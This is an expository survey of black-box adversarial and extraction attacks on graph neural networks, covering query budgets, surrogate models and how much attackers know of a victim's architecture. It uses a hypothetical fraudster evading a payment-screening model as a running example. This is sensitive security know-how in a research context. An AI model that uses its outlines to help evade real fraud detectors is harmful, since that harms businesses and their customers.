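# Black-box attacks with limited queries and the assumption that the victim's architecture is known

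## Background: graph neural networks, query interfaces and surrogate models

In a black-box attack, the attacker can send inputs to a machine learning model, called the victim, and read its outputs, but cannot look inside it. Researchers often cap the number of queries because real services charge for them or limit them. Many of these attacks also rely on an assumption about the victim's architecture. Graph neural networks (GNNs) classify the members of a network using their own attributes and those of their neighbours. Researchers studying attacks on GNNs usually assume that the victim is a graph convolutional network (GCN).

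A hypothetical company sells fraud screening to online shops, using a GNN that treats accounts as nodes and payments between them as edges. A shop pays a small fee per query, submits a buyer's account with its recent payments, and receives only the predicted class (a hard label), fraud or legitimate, with no confidence scores. The company publishes nothing about the model. An attacker has signed up as a customer and wants a set of their own accounts to be classified as legitimate.

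The company is fictional, but the arrangement is realistic. WeChat Pay, a Chinese payment service, was already running a graph-based fraud model when it hosted the online test of a newer detector in *Grad* (2025). In that system, blacklists and fixed rules block some users outright, the graph model examines the rest, and human experts confirm the high-risk cases. Zhao, Shen and colleagues note in *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) that cloud providers also offer pre-trained GNNs through public interfaces, and they give fraud detection as one example of the danger of model theft. A stolen copy exposes the model's decision boundaries, the borders between inputs it flags and inputs it passes, which a fraudster can use to evade the screening.

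### What the interface hides

The interface hides the model's architecture, weights, hyperparameters and training data, and an attack may need some of these but not others. The architecture is what the model's layers compute, how many there are and how they connect. The weights are the numbers in those layers that are learned during training. Hyperparameters are settings the designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. The training data here would be the company's past accounts and payments, with labels for the accounts it has investigated.

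In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) treat the architecture and the weights as parts of the model because the owner has paid for both. They add that searching for a good architecture, training method and hyperparameters often costs more than the final training run.

### Node classification and the GCN layer

In node classification, every node has a list of features and belongs to a class. The model is given the classes of some nodes and has to predict the rest. A common example is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers with 5,429 links between them. Each paper's features record which words it contains from a vocabulary of 1,433, and its class is one of seven subjects. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the GCN for such tasks and trained it on Cora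 using only 20 labelled papers per subject.

A GCN consists of layers, each of which computes

H′ = σ(Â H W)

Each row of the matrix H is one node's current representation. In the first layer, H is the feature matrix X. H′ is the updated matrix, and W holds the layer's weights. The activation function σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The normalised adjacency matrix Â encodes the graph's edges. It is built from the matrix A, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding 1s along the diagonal makes each node count as its own neighbour. Dividing the entry for nodes i and j by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of i's neighbours including i itself, then keeps nodes with many links from dominating the others.

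For a single node, the layer blends the node's own vector with those of its neighbours, multiplies the blend by W and applies σ. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write the blend as a plain mean, which is close enough for most purposes. One layer reaches the immediate neighbours, and each further layer reaches one step more. Kipf and Welling's standard model has two:

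Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₀) W₁)

Softmax turns each row into class probabilities. Training adjusts W₀ and W₁, the only learned parts of the formula, until the model classifies the labelled nodes correctly. An attacker who has the graph and its features, and knows that the victim is a two-layer GCN, therefore lacks only these two matrices. This attacker has a large advantage over one who knows only that some model is producing the outputs.

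The line between architecture and hyperparameters is not sharp. Kipf and Welling tuned the number of hidden units (the width of W₀) together with ordinary training settings, although it affects the network's layout. If a threat model (a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do) assumes that the attacker knows "the architecture", that may or may not include such numbers.

### How GAT, GraphSAGE and GIN differ

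Three other architectures recur in this literature, all of which change the blending step. The graph attention network (GAT), introduced in *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017), replaces the fixed mixing proportions with learned ones. It computes a score for each pair of node and neighbour from their features, then converts each node's scores into weights that sum to one, so one neighbour can count for more than another.

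Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) introduced GraphSAGE in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*. It summarises the vectors of a random sample of a node's neighbours, for instance by taking their mean, and concatenates the summary with the node's own vector. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues sums the neighbours' vectors, adds the node's own vector multiplied by 1 + ε, where ε is a fixed or learned number, and feeds the result through a small neural network.

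The effect shows in a toy example where each account has one feature, 1 if it has had a disputed payment and 0 if not, and the weights are ignored. Suppose one account is disputed and has three clean neighbours, while another is clean and has one disputed neighbour and two clean ones. The mean over the node and its neighbours is 1/4 for both accounts, so a GCN layer in its mean form gives them the same output. GraphSAGE keeps the node's own feature separate from its neighbours' mean, which gives (1, 0) for the first account and (0, 1/3) for the second.

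If one disputed account has three neighbours and another has nine, all of them disputed, the mean is 1 for both accounts, but GIN's sums, with ε at zero, are 4 and 10. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that a sum can preserve the full collection of neighbour vectors, whereas a mean preserves only their proportions. A fake payment that adds one more neighbour may therefore barely change one of these models' outputs and change another's a good deal.

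### Fixed graphs, new nodes and homophily

The Cora task is transductive, meaning that the model has all the nodes and edges of one fixed graph during training and lacks only some of the labels. In the inductive setting, the trained model has to handle nodes, or whole graphs, that were absent from training. Veličković and colleagues tested both settings. They used citation networks for the transductive setting and protein graphs from different human tissues for the inductive one, with 20 graphs for training, two for validation and two for testing.

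Hamilton and colleagues argued that production systems tend to be inductive because new posts, users and videos keep arriving. Fraud screening fits that description, since every new account is an unseen node. An attacker can therefore open new accounts and have an inductive victim model classify them, whereas a transductive model can label only the nodes in its own graph.

A GCN's performance on a graph depends a good deal on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, 2020) measures homophily as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. Under the convention in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021), a graph is typically considered highly homophilous if this fraction is at least 0.5. Papers mostly cite papers from their own field, so in a citation network a node's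 neighbours provide extra evidence about its class, and averaging in their features helps the GCN classify it. Under heterophily, where linked nodes tend to have different labels, the same averaging dilutes a node's own features with those of other classes.

Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified layer with no activation function. They assume that the features simply encode the class, that the training set contains equally many nodes of each class, and that each training node has d neighbours, a share h of them in its own class and the rest spread evenly over the other classes. If there are c classes and h is below (1 − c + 2d)/(2cd), a layer that mixes a node's features with its neighbours' misclassifies after smaller shifts between training and test data than a layer that keeps them separate. With two classes and ten neighbours, the threshold is 0.475. The assumptions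 are artificial, but the result shows that the weakness comes from mixing the features.

One of their examples of heterophily is fraud in online purchasing networks, where fraudsters link to accomplices more than to other fraudsters. So the engineers in the opening example would have had good reason to avoid a plain GCN.

### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

An evasion attack changes an input so that an already trained model gives a wrong answer. On a graph, the attacker can alter node features, add or delete edges, or inject new nodes (Jin, Li and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, 2020). A perturbation budget usually caps the total number of changes, because large changes would be easy to spot. A separate query budget caps the number of answers the attacker can get from the model.

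Jin and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who fake connections to several customers with high credit ratings to evade a detector. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) simulates collective attacks in spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. In these attacks, a gang adds nodes to the graph and chooses their features and links so that many of its fraudulent nodes pass as benign at once.

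In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data before training so that the trained model is faulty. In the running example, evasion would mean arranging payments around an account so that it passes today, while poisoning would mean planting accounts that the company will later use as training data.

An extraction attack aims at the model itself. The attacker collects the victim's answers to a set of inputs and trains a local model on them, the surrogate, so that it behaves like the victim. (Surrogate is also the word for a stand-in that the attacker obtains in some other way, for example by training on public data.)

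We can judge the copy by its accuracy or its fidelity. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which it gives the right answer, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the victim's answer, errors included. In symbols, fidelity is the probability that f_s(x) = f_v(x) for an input x from the test distribution, where f_s is the surrogate and f_v the victim. If the fraud detector wrongly passes a certain kind of account, a surrogate with high fidelity passes it too, but one that is merely accurate may not. According to Jagielski and colleagues, a thief who wants a working product cares about accuracy, while someone preparing a further attack, which they call reconnaissance, needs fidelity. The fraudster needs fidelity because he is preparing a further attack.

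No number of queries can produce an exact copy of the victim, at least for the common networks built on ReLU. Jagielski and colleagues explain that different ReLU networks can give identical outputs. For example, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. Adding a unit that never activates changes the architecture but also leaves every output unchanged. Queries can therefore at best narrow the victim down to a family of networks that behave identically but may have different architectures.

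### What the attacker knows, and how a surrogate helps

The standard labels for an attacker's knowledge are white-box, grey-box and black-box. Roughly, a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker has only its answers, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. The details vary between communities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a grey-box attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its weights.

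In Jin and colleagues' survey of attacks on graphs, a grey-box attacker lacks the model's weights but may have the training labels. A black-box attacker has neither, but can read the whole graph, including its node features, and can query the model. Neither definition mentions the architecture, so an attack that assumes a GCN could count as black-box in the graph literature but grey-box under NIST's definitions. Distinguishing how much an attacker knows about the architecture requires separate terms.

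A surrogate lets a black-box attacker use white-box methods. The fraudster would submit some accounts, record the labels and train their own GNN on them. Because the fraudster can inspect this surrogate's weights, they can compute its gradients, which indicate how its output responds to small changes in the input, and use them to find the fake payments most likely to change its label from "fraud" to "legitimate". The fraudster would then make those payments and submit the account to the company. The attack transfers if the changes designed on the surrogate also work on the victim. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same sequence for machine learning models in general, and note that some attackers train their surrogates without querying the victim.

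### The central question

To train a surrogate, the attacker has to pick an architecture. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who receives only class labels and knows nothing of the victim's weights, architecture or training graph. In the inductive setting, they nevertheless build the surrogate around a GCN encoder, the part that turns a node and its surroundings into a vector. In the transductive setting, they use GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE. Zhao and colleagues also assume an attacker who does not know the architecture, but the default model in their benchmark is a GCN with 16 hidden units.

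An attacker can use a GCN surrogate without knowing the victim's architecture. A surrogate must have some architecture, and choosing a GCN doesn't imply that the victim is one; the victims of Podhajski and colleagues include a GraphSAGE model. But the choice still needs a justification. GCNs may be so common that the guess is usually right, or the architectures may behave so similarly that a wrong guess does little to weaken the attack. The guess may also succeed in experiments because the experimenter trained the victim too and made it a GCN, in which case the success is little evidence that the attack would work on a detector somebody else built. The fraud example weakens the first justification, since heterophily gives the detector's designers a reason to use something other than a GCN.

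If the attacker cannot see the victim model, what justifies assuming it is a GCN? And if that assumption is wrong, does the attack fail, become less effective, or work about as well as before?

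## Query limits and what queries alone can achieve

An attacker who has no good reason to assume the victim is a GCN can rely only on the victim's responses to queries. Such an attack needs no surrogate, so in principle it works on any architecture. However, it usually needs many more queries, which the query limit may not allow.

### What a query limit specifies

To interpret a limit of "1,000 queries", we need to know what counts as one query (an image, an account or a whole graph), what the victim returns, and whether the attacker sees each answer before choosing the next input. For the fraud-screening company, a full statement might be that the attacker can submit 1,000 accounts one at a time and sees a hard label for each before choosing the next.

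Some forms of answer give the attacker far more information than others. With two classes, a hard label carries at most one bit. A confidence score also shows progress toward changing the label. If a fake payment lowers the fraud score from 0.95 to 0.80, the attacker learns that the payment helps, even though the label is still "fraud".

*CEGA* (2025), a method for extracting GNNs, caps the number of queries in the first batch, in each later round, and in total. Under these limits, the attacker can still adapt by using the answers from one round to choose the nodes for the next. An attacker who has to submit every query in a single batch cannot do this, even with the same total.

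*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines three settings for attacks on image classifiers. Each restricts ordinary black-box access, in which the attacker can submit any image and receives a probability for every class. The query-limited setting keeps the full probabilities but caps the number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the k most likely classes, and k can be as low as one. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees an ordered list of the top k labels without scores. When k = 1, the attacker sees only a hard label, as in the fraud example.

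These settings resembled commercial services of the time. After the first 2,500 queries, the image recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 for its detector of unsuitable images. Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for a varying number of top classes, and Google Photos labeled pictures without giving scores.

Price is not the only reason to limit queries. A service may answer slowly or cap the rate of requests, and Mumcu and Yilmaz (2023), in *Sequential Architecture-Agnostic Black-Box Attack Design and Analysis*, point out that each further query raises the risk of detection. The detector in *ATOM* (2025) checks the sequence of a user's queries for extraction attacks on GNNs. Its test data include attacks with budgets of only 35 to 500 queries, so an attacker may be detected long before cost becomes a problem.

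### Estimating a gradient from the answers

Without a surrogate, an attacker can still estimate gradients by changing the input slightly and observing how the score changes. The simplest method is to move each input value separately, once up and once down. Ilyas and colleagues attacked InceptionV3, a classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each. Estimating one gradient this way would take 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries.

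They used natural evolution strategies (NES) instead, which change all the pixels at once in random directions. Let x be the current image and F(x) the score that the victim gives to the class the attacker wants. Let u₁, …, uₙ be random vectors with normally distributed entries, and σ a small step size. The estimate is

∇F(x) ≈ (1/(σn)) Σᵢ F(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

The vectors come in opposite pairs, u and −u. For small σ, the score difference F(x + σu) − F(x − σu) is about 2σ times the slope of F along u. Each pair therefore contributes the vector u, weighted by how steeply the score rises in that direction. Averaged over many random directions, these contributions approach the true gradient, so the attacker can estimate it without knowing the victim's layers or weights.

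Ilyas and colleagues set n to 50, so each estimate takes 50 queries. The attack then moves each pixel a small step according to the sign of the estimate, keeps the total change to every pixel within a fixed bound, and repeats. Each estimate is crude because it uses only 25 pairs of directions for an image with 268,203 colour values. Many rough steps are still enough to move the image across the decision boundary, even if they don't follow the steepest route.

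When the victim returns less information, the attack must substitute for what is missing. In the partial-information setting, the target class may not be among the classes returned, so the attack starts from an image already in that class and moves it towards the original image while keeping the target class among those returned. When the victim returns only labels, the attack adds random noise to an image 50 times and uses the share of noisy copies that still get the target label as a substitute score. Each score therefore takes 50 queries, and a gradient estimate takes 50 × 50 = 2,500.

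The table shows results for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class. In the last two settings, the attacker saw only the top class. The costs are for the median number of queries at Clarifai's price, and they are illustrative because InceptionV3 was not a Clarifai model.

| Answer from the victim | Success rate | Median queries per image | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
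| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | about $22 |
| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | about $113 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,500 |

Hiding the scores raised the number of queries more than two-hundredfold but barely lowered the success rate, because the experiment let the attack run for so long. Under a limit of 10,000 queries, fewer than half of the attacks would have succeeded even with full probabilities.

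Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, whose architecture they did not know. They altered a photograph of skiers so that the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. This is a single demonstration with no success rate, but the victim was someone else's commercial model, which is rare in this literature.

### Searching for edges

This method does not carry over directly to a graph's edges, because an edge either exists or doesn't, so the attacker cannot add a little noise to it. The simplest alternative is to try every single-edge change at the target node. The attacker adds an edge between the target and one other node, or deletes the edge if it already exists, then records the victim's score and restores the graph before trying the next node.

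On a graph with N nodes, this takes N − 1 queries, or 2,707 on Cora and 169,342 on OGBN-Arxiv, a citation graph in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark. An attacker with a surrogate can estimate the effect of all these changes from one gradient computation, without querying the victim.

The search also finds only the best single change. Choosing five edges on Cora one at a time would take 13,525 queries, and testing every possible set of five would take about 1.2 quadrillion.

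Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, used 50 queries by default. They treat the task as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks an option and learns only the payoff of that option. Here an option is a set of edge changes, and the payoff comes from the victim's scores. The attacker keeps a vector v with one entry for each possible neighbour of the target node, initially all zero, and repeats four steps:

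1. Draw a random direction u of length one and compute v + δu, where δ is a very small number.
2. Flip the target's connections to the B nodes with the largest entries in this vector.
3. Query the victim on the changed graph and compute a loss L, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class.
4. Use (N/δ) L u as a gradient estimate, take a step that should reduce the loss, and move v back into the permitted range if necessary.

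The fourth step resembles NES with a single sample. Its estimate is very noisy, but it uses only one query per round, whereas the older gradient-estimation method that Wang, Li and Zhou used for comparison needs 2N, or 5,416 on Cora. By default, the attacker may change five edges on a citation graph, and each change uses a random amount, between 1 and 5, of a total budget of 25. The attacker must know the target's current neighbours and receive confidence scores.

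On three citation graphs, the attack reached success rates above 80%, and in some cases above 90%, against a GCN and against SGC, a simplified GCN without activation functions between its layers. The strongest competing attack, which used reinforcement learning, reached at most 80% and needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for similar results. On images converted to graphs, the attack had a 60% success rate against GIN.

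With 50 queries and five changes per query, the attack tries at most 250 of the 2,707 possible edge changes at a Cora node. It is therefore unlikely to find the best five, so its success suggests that many combinations work. Cora is easier to attack this way than many other graphs because its papers have only about four links each on average, so five fake edges can outnumber a node's real ones. In a payment network, five fake payments would probably matter less to an account with hundreds of real ones.

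Wang, Li and Zhou also prove that the attack's regret, its total shortfall from the best fixed set of changes, grows no faster than √N · T^(3/4) over T queries, up to a constant. The bound on the average shortfall per query therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many queries. The proof assumes a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is generally not convex. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem for what happens within 50 queries.

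The algorithm doesn't depend on the victim's architecture, but the node classification tests cover only two closely related models. Wang, Li and Zhou leave a hard-label version for future work. They cite a 2021 hard-label attack by Mu and colleagues, but it targets the classification of whole graphs.

### Injecting new nodes

A fraudster usually cannot alter payments between other people's accounts, but can open new accounts. Node injection attacks therefore add nodes and leave the existing graph unchanged. This makes gradient estimation usable again, since the features of an injected node may be continuous numbers.

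*Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) applies the NES formula to those features. If the features are binary, the attack flips one at a time and keeps the flips that reduce the loss. It links each target node to exactly one fake node, which avoids a separate search over edges. Instead, it assigns a group of targets to each fake node, putting together targets that are vulnerable to similar fake features. The attacker needs the victim's scores, but knows nothing about the architecture and sees only the targets and their surroundings.

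*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) presents a more recent attack, TIRBA, which uses reinforcement learning. TIRBA may add only one node, with a single edge to the target, so it can only choose the new node's features. It finds the victim's second most likely class for the target, averages the features of accessible nodes in that class, and steers the new node's features towards this average. After each attempt, it queries the victim and receives a reward if the victim's loss on its original prediction has risen. A neural network learns from these rewards which features to generate.

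The next table gives the share of target nodes that the victim misclassified before and after the attack. The "random" column shows the effect of injecting a node at random.

| Victim and graph | No attack | Random | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 19.80% | 23.66% | 63.80% |
| SGC, Cora | 21.50% | 26.14% | 69.06% |
| GAT, Cora | 21.00% | 22.02% | 51.08% |
| GCN, Pubmed | 23.70% | 62.80% | 88.76% |
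| GAT, Pubmed | 23.60% | 63.42% | 93.98% |

On Cora, the guided search causes nearly all of the damage. On Pubmed, a larger citation graph, a random node causes more than half of the damage, so the queries contribute less to the high final figures. The attack does not assume an architecture, but the victim's architecture still affects the outcome. GAT is the hardest of these victims to fool on Cora but is easier to fool than the GCN on Pubmed.

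Lan and Yuan describe the number of queries as limited but do not state the limit. Their stated budget covers only nodes, edges and features. This makes it impossible to compare TIRBA's query efficiency with that of the bandit attack.

Some researchers prefer to query the victim directly because a surrogate may have the wrong architecture. For this reason, the attack in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) copies the target's own features onto the injected node, then uses the victim's scores to decide which few to change. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025) applies the same reasoning to victims that combine a GNN with a language model, arguing that an ordinary surrogate cannot closely imitate the features the language model produces from each node's text.

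Ma and colleagues' own results support this only weakly. Their attack uses an evolutionary search that generates many candidate nodes, queries the victim to see how much each one shifts nearby predictions, and recombines the best. With an injection budget of 5%, it cut accuracy on Cora from 80.95% to 62.02%. Nettack, an older attack that designs its changes on a surrogate, cut it to 62.59%. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, a surrogate-based text attack cut accuracy to 60.95%, slightly lower than the 61.35% their attack reached. In these cases, a mismatched surrogate seems to have weakened the attacks only slightly.

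These injection attacks all need confidence scores. *PEANUT* (2026) avoids surrogates and lengthy optimisation but needs even more access to the victim, because it relies on node embeddings, the vectors the victim model computes for individual nodes. The fraud-screening company returns only hard labels, so none of these attacks would work against it without modification.

### Why graph budgets are hard to compare

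An image classifier normally takes one image and returns one answer, so "10,000 queries" has a fairly clear meaning. A GNN can take a whole graph and return an answer for every node. If a service accepts graphs of 250 nodes, 100 queries can produce 25,000 node labels, while an attacker limited to one node per query would get only 100.

Limits set as percentages cause a different problem, because they give the attacker more labels on larger graphs. *Dagger* (2026), an extraction attack, limits the attacker to 5% of the graph's nodes. That would be 135 nodes on Cora and 8,467 on OGBN-Arxiv, more than 60 times as many.

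| Source | Type of attack | Stated budget | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and Zhou | Edge changes | 50 queries and 5 edges per target (default for citation graphs) | Scores |
| Lan and Yuan | Node injection | 1 node and 1 edge per target | Scores |
| Ma and colleagues | Node injection | Injected nodes: 1%, 3% or 5% | Scores |
| *Dagger* | Extraction | 5% of the graph's nodes | Hard labels |
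| Zhao and colleagues | Extraction | Multipliers from 0.05 to 1.00 | Labels or scores |

The two node injection budgets limit the perturbation, not the number of queries. The evolutionary search of Ma and colleagues evaluates a population of candidates over several generations for each node it injects, so injecting even a few nodes can take many queries.

The absolute number of queries is also not enough to show how much information an attacker has. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), which concerns large GNNs pre-trained on many graphs, includes experiments with budgets of 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 queries. The value of each budget to the attacker depends on what accompanies a query because, as Zhao and colleagues note, a node's prediction also depends on its neighbours' features and edges.

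In *Dagger*, each query consists of a node and its surroundings up to two steps away, but the attacker may include only nodes from the permitted 5%, so many nodes are submitted with few or no neighbours. An attacker with the same number of queries and access to the full neighbourhoods would be in a much stronger position, because the answers would show how the victim combines a node with its neighbours.

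### Exchanging queries for an assumed architecture

Attacks that start from a surrogate need far fewer queries. *Blackknife* (2026) rewires graphs that contain several types of nodes and edges, and sends the victim no queries while designing the changes. Instead, the attacker trains a surrogate on the target nodes' immediate connections and known labels. This approach needs fewer queries because the attacker already has data, labels and a model that behaves enough like the victim.

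If the surrogate model is too different from the victim, the attack can fail. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 attack in which Liu, Chen, Liu and Song targeted Clarifai's image classifier using several surrogates and no queries to the victim. Only 18% of their targeted adversarial images worked.

Mumcu and Yilmaz propose a compromise called sequential attack strategy selection (SASS), which spends a modest number of queries on checking the guess. The attacker starts with several candidate models and prepares adversarial images on each of them. Images from every candidate then go to the victim in batches. If the victim returns only labels, qᵢ is the share of candidate i's images in the batch that it misclassifies. For each pair of candidates, the attacker keeps a running total

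Λᵢⱼ ← Λᵢⱼ + log(qᵢ/qⱼ)

which rises when candidate i's images work better than candidate j's. Once a total passes a positive or negative threshold, the attacker stops and uses the better candidate. A higher threshold costs more queries but makes a wrong choice less likely.

This works very well when the victim is among the candidates. In a test with two candidates (the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S), SASS always recognised ResNet-50. It needed an average of 2.7 queries with class probabilities and 20 with labels alone, and every attack then succeeded.

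When the victim is not among the candidates, SASS can at best choose a similar model, which may not be enough for the attack to succeed. In one test, the victim was the transformer ViT-B, and the candidates were DeiT-S, also a transformer, and a convolutional network. SASS chose DeiT-S 98.1% of the time, but the attack succeeded in only 52% of cases.

Mumcu and Yilmaz then tried four candidates against ten victims, using labels only. The average success rate was 91.12%, with about 306 queries. These were untargeted attacks, in which any wrong class counts as a success. Four of the ten victims were also candidates, so the following averages, calculated from Mumcu and Yilmaz's results, cover only the other six. The two single-surrogate rows use the same method of generating adversarial images as the SASS candidates.

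| Approach | Average success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S as the only surrogate | 87.1% | 0 |
| InceptionV3 as the only surrogate | 60.3% | 0 |
| SASS with four candidates | 87.5% | 414 |

An attacker who happened to choose DeiT-S would have done as well as SASS without querying the victim, while one who chose InceptionV3 would have done much worse. The 414 queries therefore protected against a poor first guess but gave almost no improvement over a good one. Since an attacker cannot tell in advance whether their guess is good, the queries may still be worth making.

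Targeted attacks depend much more than untargeted ones on identifying the victim's model correctly. When the victim was InceptionV3 and it was among the five candidates, SASS succeeded 98.36% of the time, using about 56 label-only queries to identify the model. The NES attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries per image. But when Mumcu and Yilmaz prepared targeted images on one model and tried them on another, at most 0.26% worked, even between InceptionV3 and ResNet-50, which are both convolutional networks. SASS is therefore of little use for targeted attacks unless the victim is among the candidates.

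This contrast probably overstates the value of knowing the architecture. The victims were publicly available pre-trained models, so a correct match gave the attacker the victim's weights as well as its architecture. Mumcu and Yilmaz say that identifying the victim turns the attack into a white-box one. The fraud-screening company trained its model privately, so an attacker who correctly guessed that it was a GAT would still have to train a surrogate with different weights. The SASS experiments do not measure how well an attack would transfer from such a surrogate.

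## What it means for the architecture to be known, assumed or unknown

A correct match in SASS also gave the attacker the victim's weights, which an attacker who knows the architecture usually doesn't have. Describing an attacker as knowing the architecture therefore doesn't specify how much help they have.

### A scale of architecture knowledge

The table divides knowledge of the fraud detector's architecture into five levels, roughly from most to least.

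| Level | What the attacker knows | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact layout | It is a two-layer GCN with 16 hidden units and known training settings | The weights |
| Family | It is a GCN | Depth, width, training settings and weights |
| Public component | It contains a particular published, pre-trained model | The private layers around that model, and any changes to its weights |
| GNN only | It is some kind of GNN | How it combines an account with its neighbours |
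| Nothing | It answers "fraud" or "legitimate" | Whether it is a GNN at all |

If a model with this exact layout were trained on Cora, the attacker would be missing only its 23,040 weights (1,433 × 16 in the first matrix and 16 × 7 in the second) and any bias terms. The attacker would also know that changing the features of a node three links from the target cannot affect the target's prediction, because the GCN has only two layers. An attacker who knows only the model family cannot rule out such changes.

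An attacker who knows only the victim's family may not be able to tell how easy it is to fool, because depth can also matter a great deal. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, trained structure2vec, a GNN that sums neighbours' vectors, to tell whether a random graph has one, two or three disconnected parts. They then attacked it by changing edges, using only the victim's labels as feedback. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, accuracy fell from 93% to 43% when the victim did two rounds of summing, but only from 99% to 91% when it did five. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the five-round victim did worse, with accuracy falling to 49%, compared with 61% for the two-round victim.

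It is hard to rank knowing a public component of the model against knowing a private architecture in full. Suppose the company builds its detector from a published graph model and adds one private layer. An attacker who recognises the published model can download its weights, while an attacker who knows the exact layout of a fully private model cannot. But if the company has retrained the published model on its own payments, the downloaded weights only approximate those in the detector.

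Knowing only that the victim is a GNN can be enough for some attacks. *LINKTELLER* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who supplies node features to a service that keeps the edges private. The attacker changes one node's features and observes how the predictions for other nodes change. A large change in another node's prediction suggests an edge between the two nodes, because GNNs pass information along edges whatever their exact design.

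In graph papers, an "unknown" architecture usually means this fourth level. The attacker in Podhajski and colleagues' paper, for example, knows that the victim is a GNN but not which architecture it has. An attacker at the bottom of the scale has to allow for victims that aren't GNNs. A real fraud detector might be a set of decision trees that use hand-made statistics, such as the number of payments an account made last week.

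### When the surrogate happens to match

An attacker who correctly guesses that the victim is a GCN knows no more than one who makes the same guess and is wrong, but has a better surrogate. We therefore need to know how often the surrogate's architecture matched the victim's in an experiment, as well as what the attacker was assumed to know.

Let p be the share of victims that have the surrogate's architecture. If the attack succeeds at rate s₁ on matching victims and s₂ on the others, its average success rate is

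p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₂

Suppose s₁ is 80% and s₂ is 50%. An experimenter who tests only matching victims will report 80%, while one who tests three architectures equally often, including the surrogate's, will report 60%. The two experiments differ only in the experimenter's choice of victims.

Some of Zhao and colleagues' experiments have this three-victim form, with a GCN as the fixed surrogate and a GCN, a GAT and a GraphSAGE model as victims. Their attacker does not use the fact that there are only three possibilities. An attacker who knew the list could train a surrogate of each kind and use a few queries to choose between them, as in SASS. Knowing the list would therefore put the attacker between "family" and "GNN only" on the scale.

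This design is much better than testing a GCN alone, since it shows the results for each victim separately. An average over the three would be harder to interpret because it would weight them equally, and there is no particular reason to think that a third of deployed models are GCNs.

### Assumptions that enter through the experiment

A paper can state that the attacker doesn't know the architecture while its experiments supply that knowledge anyway. Metattack, the poisoning attack that Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, introduced, is a clear case. They assume that the attacker has no access to the victim's weights or outputs and no knowledge of its architecture. The attacker does have the full graph and the training labels, and uses them to train this surrogate:

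f(A, X) = softmax(Â²XW)

This is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. Kipf and Welling's formula then becomes softmax(Â(ÂXW₀)W₁), and we can merge W₀ and W₁ into a single matrix W. Zügner and Günnemann then train victims on the poisoned graph, and their main example is a GCN.

Zügner and Günnemann's assumption that the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture is true of their algorithm, which never uses the victim model. It holds less well in an experiment where the victim is a two-layer GCN, because the surrogate has the same family and depth and lacks only the activation function. Such an experiment shows how the attack performs when the attacker guesses the architecture almost correctly. They also report that the attack transfers to unsupervised node embeddings, which is better evidence of how it performs when the attacker doesn't know the architecture.

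Knowledge of the victim's architecture can enter an experiment even when the experimenters are trying to keep it out. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments on seven attacks. For each attack, they used the same surrogate against every victim, because a real attacker may not know the victim's architecture. They also tuned the surrogates, as a sensible attacker would. But they chose the hyperparameters of surrogates and victims from the same grids, which cover settings such as the number of layers and the embedding size.

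When the surrogate and the victim are both GCNs, this helps the attacker a good deal. The experimenters choose both models by validation accuracy on clean data, so the two searches are likely to settle on similar layouts. An attacker who supposedly knows nothing about the architecture may therefore end up close to the top of the scale. Someone attacking the fraud-screening company would have neither its grid nor its validation data. The problem affects Ngo and colleagues' tests on GraphSAGE, GIN and several defended models less, because a GCN surrogate differs from those victims whatever its settings.

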